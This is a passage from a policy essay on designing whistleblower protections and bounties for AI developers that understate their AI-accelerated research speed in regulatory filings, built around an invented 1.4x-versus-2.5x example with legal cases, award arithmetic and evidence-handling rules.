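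The estimate alone would therefore rarely be enough. In Anthropic's staff polls, employees who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone with a copy of that poll would have a number more than eight times as high as a filing of 1.4x. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

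An estimate is stronger evidence if the company acted on it. The best records would be a budget, a hiring plan or a release schedule for the next model that assumed 2.5x. A draft of the filing that included 2.5x before someone deleted it would show that the people who wrote it knew about the estimate and once thought it belonged there. With both a plan and a draft, the engineer would have a good case even if nobody could establish the true speed.

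A company may have an honest reason to leave evidence out of a public document. When Anthropic blacked out much of METR's November report, its co-founder Sam McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive and said publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That would be a much weaker reason to leave evidence out of a confidential filing to a government agency.

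A low figure could also come from an honest disagreement. The company's measurement team might calculate 2.5x, and its research managers might reject the result because it counts only the tasks that AI does best. The managers then file 1.4x and believe it. The engineer could hold the same dated estimate as in the previous case, and might sincerely think the managers were lying.

Records that explain the rejection would distinguish the two cases. Written objections from before the deadline, a second calculation, or a plan for the next model based on 1.4x would support the company. If no one wrote down a reason until investigators asked for one, an agency should be more suspicious. An insider may have only the records that support the accusation.

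METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is the closest real parallel. After seeing a private version of the report and other confidential data, METR wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

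This does not show that Anthropic misled anyone. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also invited METR in and let it publish the criticism. Specialists with eleven weeks of access could say only that an earlier crossing was plausible, so an engineer with a single spreadsheet would struggle to prove that it happened.

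A tip about an honest disagreement should not lead to a penalty or an award, but it could still be useful. An agency that learned of a serious internal estimate above 2x might open the review that the company had avoided through its filing, and could do so without alleging fraud.

### Who would know

METR believed that the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. If that is typical, very few people at a developer could fully explain how it calculated its figure. They would be the best witnesses but also the easiest to identify, because the company would have few people to suspect if a tip contained the whole calculation.

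Many more employees see only one part. A researcher sees the benchmark scores, an infrastructure engineer sees the spending on agents, and a lawyer sees the draft filing. The researcher who knows about the 2.5x may never learn that the company filed 1.4x, especially if the filing is confidential, as summaries under SB 53 are. The lawyer may have no reason to doubt the 1.4x. Only people who know both numbers can recognise the understatement, so the chance of a tip depends on how many do.

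Employees could compare what they know, but each conversation would raise the risk of the company finding out. An agency could combine their information more safely by keeping incomplete tips and searching them when a new one arrives. Nobody appears to have tested this approach with AI companies. The SEC already allows several whistleblowers to share an award, but someone who supplied one benchmark score could expect only a small part of it.

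Outside evaluators also have limited access to information. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. It described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow and said the company had denied a small number of its requests for data. An employee who knew that a company had withheld the decisive file from its evaluators would have valuable evidence for an agency, even without a copy.

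AI agents may reduce the number of human witnesses. According to Business Today, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors reviewed their activity, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers at OpenAI ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. A researcher who supervises 16 agents can't know the details of each task as well as someone who does the work alone.

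AI agents could also do much of the quarterly calculation. Today a company that wanted a lower figure might need an analyst to change the baseline, a colleague to check the result and a manager to approve it. If agents did the first two jobs, it might need only the manager. An AI agent could not claim an award, and it has no job that a law against retaliation could protect.

Agents could also leave better evidence than people do. A manager can ask an analyst aloud to omit the unreleased models, and the only record will be the analyst's memory. The same request to an agent is usually written and dated, and the agent's log may show the figure before and after the change. No one appears to have studied whether better records would make up for the loss of witnesses. That would depend on how long the company kept the logs, who could read them, and whether anyone outside the company knew they existed.

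### Taking evidence out of the company

An insider who finds a file showing that a figure was understated may not be free to copy it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives insiders immunity from trade secret liability for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, and for documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. It does not cover disclosures to a journalist, a friend at another company or an outside evaluator such as METR.

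The immunity protects against trade secret claims, but the company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. The act does not excuse unlawful access either, so an engineer who used a colleague's password to open the 2.5x estimate could face legal consequences even if the estimate proved the violation.

An employee may have to prove the immunity in court. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity under the act, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the suit at the start because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or whether he had used them for anything else.

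A whistleblower who takes too many documents can be held liable for it. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee copied almost eleven gigabytes of her employer's files and later brought a qui tam suit. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court was willing to consider an exception for whistleblowers, but said that such an exception would not cover such indiscriminate copying. An engineer who took the estimate, the worksheet and three messages would be much safer than one who downloaded the research team's shared drive.

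The 2.5x estimate might sit in the same folder as files that would be dangerous if stolen, such as training methods a rival could use or instructions for accessing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). An insider has good reason not to copy the other files, because they would not help prove a false filing and would be easier to steal from a personal laptop than from the company's servers. Sending classified material from government contracts through an ordinary tip form could be a crime.

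A company's lawyers will probably comment on drafts of an important filing, and their confidential advice is usually *privileged*, so investigators generally can't use it without the company's consent. The privilege doesn't cover communications that a client used to commit a crime or fraud, but a court may have to decide whether that exception applies. The draft with the deleted 2.5x could therefore be the best evidence but also the hardest to use. If an insider sends it straight to the agency, the investigators who read it might have to leave the case.

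Before the agency sees the documents, an insider's lawyer can remove those the case doesn't need and set aside any that may be privileged. The lawyer can also submit the tip without naming the client, as the SEC allows, and ask the agency for a secure way to deliver files. It is safer for the insider to contact the lawyer from a personal device, since employers can often read messages on their own systems. A lawyer who handles securities cases may not be able to tell a damaging estimate from a routine benchmark score, so the insider would have to explain in writing what each file means.

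The safest choice is often to take nothing and write down from memory where the company keeps the file, when it last changed and who discussed it. These notes would probably be too little for a qui tam complaint, but they could be enough for a tip. The agency can then order the company to preserve the file and hand it over. Deleting it to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than a fine for reporting 1.4x.

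## How a bounty for AI reports could be designed

No existing American programme would reliably pay the engineer for exposing the 1.4x filing, so a legislature that wanted to pay for tips would have to write a new scheme. It could copy much of the design from programmes in finance and export control, but it would have little research on AI companies to guide it.

### Proposals so far

The most detailed proposal comes from Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of RAND. To find out why people report, they drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. They typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case and recorded 58 facts about it. The cases began between 1978 and 2020 and came from 15 industries.

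Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the tip.

The 30 people in the sample were all famous whistleblowers whose tips had worked. The sample includes nobody who kept silent, so it can't show how people who report differ from those who don't. Only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have paid them, so the small share with a financial motive (27%, against at least 87% with a moral one) is weak evidence of how employees would respond to a real bounty.

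Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They recommend paying whistleblowers a large share of the sanction and setting sanctions high enough to outweigh what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. They also recommend banning retaliation and offering witness protection to people who face threats of violence. The office would accept anonymous tips, protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity, and have enough staff and money to process what it receives. It would also publicise the programme, build trust by showing that the programme works, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation.

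They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10% to 30%, unless sanctions are very large, because AI researchers may give up unusually lucrative careers. They also warn that companies could use a very generous scheme as an argument against audits, and say that expanding a scheme gradually may be wiser.

Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. There is at least one more, a 2025 law review article called *Silicon Sentinels*, on using whistleblower protections to manage AI risk. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, cites it in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026).

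The closest Congress has come to an AI bounty is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would let the Commerce Department pay people who report breaches of export controls 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The SEC's awards fall in the same range, but the SEC must pay whistleblowers who qualify. The bill says only that the department "may" pay an award, so it could collect a fine and pay the whistleblower nothing.

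In August 2024, the Justice Department began a three-year pilot that pays for tips about certain corporate crimes from another source of money, the property it confiscates from offenders. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, says that the department's incentives encourage people to report outside the company quickly. The pilot would fit the invented example badly, because confiscation works best when a crime brings in a traceable sum, and a company that files 1.4x instead of 2.5x mainly gains time.

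The newest federal AI bills are at an early stage. By late November, Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act had only a section-by-section summary and no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues' account of the revision mentions no awards. Three other members of Congress released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors could still change how either bill rewards or protects insiders, and California's legislature could make similar changes when it takes up the governor's recommendations.

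### Which false reports should earn an award

A law could pay for exposing any misleading statement about research speed. That would cover a company that chose a convenient baseline to keep its reported speedup below 2x, but it would also let people seek awards over any disagreement about method. A narrower law could cover only figures that the company knew were false. Managers could then defend a reported figure by saying that they had seen a 2.5x estimate and preferred the lower one.

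A better rule would require each developer to file its best estimate, list any other estimate it had used to decide on budgets, hiring or training runs, and explain why it preferred the one it filed. A company with an honest disagreement could comply by reporting 1.4x, listing the 2.5x and giving its reasons, though the agency could still open a review. Omitting the 2.5x would itself be a violation, whatever the true speed was, and the engineer could show the omission with a single planning document.

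Companies might respond by making fewer estimates. They would find it hard to plan a training run costing billions of dollars with no idea how fast their research was going, but they could keep their estimates vague. The rule could therefore also require them to calculate the speed of their research each quarter by a fixed method. Guesses in a chat channel shouldn't count as estimates, or companies would have to file hundreds of them.

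The engineer might also send a useful tip about a company that had complied with the law. Paying for such tips would reward people for handing over the secrets of honest companies, and the office would receive many more complaints about method. Protection from retaliation suits these tips better than a bounty.

### How much to pay

An award set as a percentage of the penalty is large only if the penalty is large. Under export law, the maximum civil fine can be twice the value of the illegal sale, so the fine and the award both grow with the offence. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, calculated that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was making chips for Huawei, a Chinese company under American export restrictions. An AI law could similarly tie the maximum fine to the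 cost of the training run that the company was able to start early because it reported a false figure.

Beri and Baker's second recommendation can be written as a simple condition. A company that cares only about money will be deterred if

*d* × *F* > *G*

where *d* is the chance that the authorities catch it, *F* is the fine and *G* is what it gains from the false report. Suppose that avoiding a review is worth $300 million and the chance of getting caught is one in four. The fine must then exceed $1.2 billion. If awards raised the chance to one in two, a fine of just over $600 million would be enough.

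The penalties in the bills before Congress are well below either figure. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow about $90 million for one violation that lasted a quarter. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on shutting down dangerous systems, has penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $180 million over 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast.

If a legislature won't raise the penalties, it could guarantee a minimum award from a fund. The Senate's chip bill would create a fund financed by fines. Grunewald thinks this could work from the start because the agency that enforces export controls has collected a median of $13 million a year in penalties since 1996. An AI agency would start with no money from fines, so developers would have to pay into its fund. Ten companies paying $1 million a year each could finance two $5 million awards a year.

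A $5 million award for exposing a $1 million violation would give employees a reason to stage one. A very large company is unlikely to risk a scandal for a few million dollars, but two of its employees might if one could lower the figure and the other report it while their employer paid the fine. Grunewald knows of no such scheme under the existing programmes, but their awards are smaller than the sanction. To deter such schemes, the fund could pay the guaranteed minimum only when the agency finds that senior managers knew the figure was false, a condition two junior employees couldn't meet by themselves.

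Very large penalties create the opposite problem, because the award can be far more than most people would need to come forward. For example, 30% of $1.2 billion is $360 million. The Justice Department's pilot pays up to 30% of the first $100 million and up to 5% of the next $400 million, so no award can exceed $50 million. A similar scale would suit AI reports, because a larger award probably wouldn't persuade a researcher who would refuse $50 million.

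### Agency award or private suit

An agency that controls the award can also fail to pursue a good case. A recent chip enforcement case shows how little control an informant would have. Citing the *New York Times*, Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department placed Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

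A private suit would give the engineer another option, and Grunewald notes that Congress could allow such suits alongside agency awards. For AI reports, though, the private suit is the weaker choice. The constitutional objections are stronger when the government has lost no money. A suit would also bring a dispute about confidential research into court, where the company would have to litigate over every document it wanted to keep sealed.

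Legislators could get some of the benefit of a private suit without its risks. They could make the award mandatory once the agency collects a fine, as Congress did for the SEC. They could also require the agency to give written reasons when it closes a credible case, and let the engineer ask a court to order a decision if the agency misses its deadline. If legislators also let state attorneys general enforce the same reporting rule, the engineer could send the tip to two authorities and claim an award from whichever collected a fine. State enforcement would also make it harder for a federal administration to protect a favoured developer by stopping its own agency from acting.

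### Who should be able to claim

Contractors should qualify on the same terms as employees, because a contractor who maintains the dashboard used for the filing may know as much as any employee. The Senate's chip bill covers any individual, including foreigners, except federal employees doing their jobs and people on certain sanctions lists.

Outside evaluators are a harder case because they don't work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. Federal law already protects employees of government subcontractors in a similar way.

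Gitau and colleagues write about protecting evaluators, and paying them raises a separate problem. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily could shut them out if each stood to earn millions from finding a violation. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may need smaller rewards, or none, because finding problems is already their job. Evaluators should therefore get protection from the start, and awards only if a law requires developers to admit them.

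The chip bill generally denies awards to compliance and internal audit staff unless they first report inside the company and wait 120 days. It makes exceptions if the company is obstructing an investigation or the information could prevent serious financial harm. For a quarterly AI report, 120 days is too long, because the company would file its next false figure before the compliance officer could qualify for an award. A two-week wait would still give managers time to correct an honest mistake.

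People who helped prepare the false filing often have the best evidence. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had some part in the wrongdoing. An analyst who entered 1.4x on a manager's orders should receive a reduced award, and the manager should receive nothing. If analysts could not expect an award, the company could silence witnesses by giving each a small part in the filing.

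### Keeping the engineer's name secret

Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, but the sample was of famous whistleblowers, so it is a poor guide to how many people want to stay unknown. The chip bill would let people report anonymously through a lawyer, although the government could demand a name before it paid an award.

Keeping a whistleblower's name secret may not help much if only ten people know about the 2.5x estimate. When the agency asks for the document that contains it, managers will realise that someone talked and start working out who. The agency could hide its reasons for the request by also demanding records from developers at random.

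Suppose the agency has a tip about any given developer in 5% of quarters and always follows it up, and each quarter also checks a random 20% of the developers it has no tip about. It would then contact a given developer in 24% of quarters (5% plus a fifth of 95%). A developer that received a demand for its estimates could infer only a 21% chance that a tip had prompted it, compared with 100% if the agency never made random checks. The demand would have to cover all of the quarter's estimates, because a request for one file would identify the engineer who sent the tip. This means more work for the agency, but random checks might also find a false figure that nobody had reported.

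### Staff who can judge a tip

Critics of the SEC's programme, cited by Beri and Baker, say 30 to 50 people there sort tens of thousands of tips a year. An AI office would deal with only a few large developers, so it should receive far fewer tips. If it received 500 a year and each took an expert three days on average, about seven specialists could handle them.

Those seven would be hard to find because people with the right expertise earn far more at the companies they would be investigating. An office could borrow experts from universities or testing organisations for a year or two. It would have to bar anyone who holds shares in a developer, which would rule out many former employees.

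An office without enough resources could receive good tips and be unable to use them. AIWI considers an agency with the power to act to be as important as legal protection for whistleblowers. Agencies can have very few staff for this kind of work. In export enforcement, one American officer was responsible for investigations and inspections across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia when Grunewald wrote in June 2025.

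Deadlines would make it easier to see when the government is neglecting a report. Under the chip bill, the government must decide within 60 days whether a report is credible and open a formal investigation if it is. It must also update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. An AI law could copy both rules, but the first decision should come sooner, since a company can edit or delete an estimate within hours.

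### Records a tipster can point to

A tip is safer and more useful if an engineer can name a record that the company must keep. Developers should have to preserve each quarter's estimates, the data and methods behind them, every draft of the filing, and the logs of any AI agents that worked on it. Keeping these records for five years would be long enough for most investigations.

A *cryptographic hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, could show whether a company had changed a file after reporting to the agency. Changing even one digit in the file produces a different code. When it filed its report, the company would send the agency the codes for its worksheets and keep the worksheets themselves. If a tip arrived a year later, the agency could demand a worksheet, recalculate its code and compare the two codes. A match would show that the company hadn't altered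 the file since the filing. It wouldn't show that the company had sent codes for every file, so the agency would still need someone who knew that a worksheet was missing.

Some managers will stop writing things down, but a large research organisation can't easily plan by word of mouth, and an order to keep the estimate off the record would itself be worth reporting. Security is a more serious problem, because an archive that explains how a developer speeds up its research would be valuable to thieves. The archive should therefore stay on the company's own protected systems, with the agency holding only the codes.

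### Ways a bounty could backfire

Slowly lowering the award percentage for late tips won't stop insiders from waiting while daily penalties build up. Suppose penalties grow by $1 million a day, and the whistleblower's share starts at 30% and falls by one percentage point for each month of delay after the first. A tip on day 30 would earn 30% of $30 million, or $9 million, while a tip on day 60 would earn 29% of $60 million, or $17.4 million.

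The law could remove the incentive to delay reporting by basing the award on only the first 30 days of penalties, however long the violation lasted. The company would still pay for every day, but the engineer would gain nothing by waiting and might lose the award to a colleague. The law would also have to treat a run of false quarterly figures as one violation in calculating the award. Otherwise, the engineer could wait for the company to file a second false figure and then collect twice.

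Employers worry more that staff will skip internal channels. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample reported internally first, but at least 83% eventually reported externally, so most of those who started internally seem to have found that it wasn't enough. An AI programme could give credit for internal reports without requiring them. If an engineer told a manager first and went to the agency within two weeks, their place in the queue would date from the internal report. The engineer would still receive an award if the company confessed to the agency after the internal report.

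The company also needs a reason to report itself. The Justice Department's pilot gives favourable treatment to companies that report themselves within 120 days of an internal complaint. An AI agency could waive most of the fine for a developer that corrected its figure within two weeks of such a complaint. The engineer's award would have to be a share of the fine before this reduction, or the engineer would lose money by complaining internally first.

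A bounty also gives a company a reason to restrict what its staff may see, and having fewer witnesses could easily cancel out the award's effect. The simplest remedy is to require developers to show the filed figure to all their research staff. Many researchers will know roughly how fast the work is going, or will have seen a plan that assumed 2.5x, but they can't recognise the filed 1.4x as false if they never see it. The figure reveals little that a rival could use.

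The law would also have to stop companies from using contracts to keep people quiet. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a company couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who had already made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to ban attempts to discourage reporting in the first place, as the SEC's rule does. They also want it to protect people who help a colleague report, which matters when one engineer knows the estimate and another has seen the filing.

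The objection that a bounty could leak secrets to rivals or foreign states should shape the programme most. Awards give employees a reason to collect secret files, and a spy caught copying them could claim to be preparing a tip. The office would become a target because it would hold the names of unhappy insiders at every major developer. A foreign intelligence service could also set up a fake tip site and wait for engineers to use it.

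Most of this risk comes from moving documents, so in its first form the agency should ask only for a description of the records. Investigators could then read them on the company's premises. The award should not increase with the number of files an insider brings, and anyone who takes model weights or training methods should lose it. Like the Senate's chip bill, the law should also generally bar awards for information obtained through a crime. The agency would lose some evidence under these limits, because a company could destroy a file before investigators arrived. For this kind of violation, that risk is better than having copies of a frontier developer's research on personal laptops.

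### The invented example from tip to payment

Suppose Congress adopts these choices, along with the July federal bill's maximum of $1 million a day. On the first day, the company files 1.4x, omits the 2.5x estimate and shows the filed figure to its research staff. An engineer who worked on the plan for the next model remembers that the plan assumed 2.5x.

The engineer calls a lawyer from a personal phone. On day 12, the lawyer sends the agency an anonymous tip that names the plan, its date and three people who approved it. The lawyer keeps a statement that the engineer signed under penalty of perjury. On day 20, the agency orders the company to preserve all the quarter's estimates, and sends the same order to two other developers it picked at random.

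Investigators read the plan at the company's offices on day 50. The managers call the 2.5x figure a rough draft, but the company had used it to decide how many chips to order, so the rule required the company to list it. The agency opens the review that the company had tried to avoid. On day 90, the company corrects its filing, and the penalties stop at $90 million. It pays in full two years later, after an appeal. The engineer receives 30% of the first 30 days' penalties, which is $9 million, or a tenth of the total.

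The case could fail at several points.

| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The engineer compares the two numbers | The plan never states a multiple, or only a few managers see it |
| The engineer reports | The engineer fears exposure, or trusts the managers' explanation |
| A specialist assesses the tip | The office has nobody who understands it |
| Investigators secure the plan | The company has deleted it and kept no other copy |
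| The agency proves the omission | The company shows that it never relied on the 2.5x |
| Officials pursue the case | The administration wants to protect the developer |
| The company pays | A court overturns the fine, or the agency settles cheaply |

The last five steps come after the tip. If each independently had an 80% chance of going well, the engineer would have about a one-in-three chance of an award. That chance of a $9 million award two years away would be worth about $2.7 million today at a 5% discount rate, more than the $2 million loss assumed earlier.

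A low settlement could reverse that result. If the agency usually accepted a third of the maximum fine, the award would fall to $3 million and its value today to about $0.9 million. Unless the engineer also had a strong moral motive, protection from retaliation would have to offset more than half of the $2 million loss before reporting was worth it.
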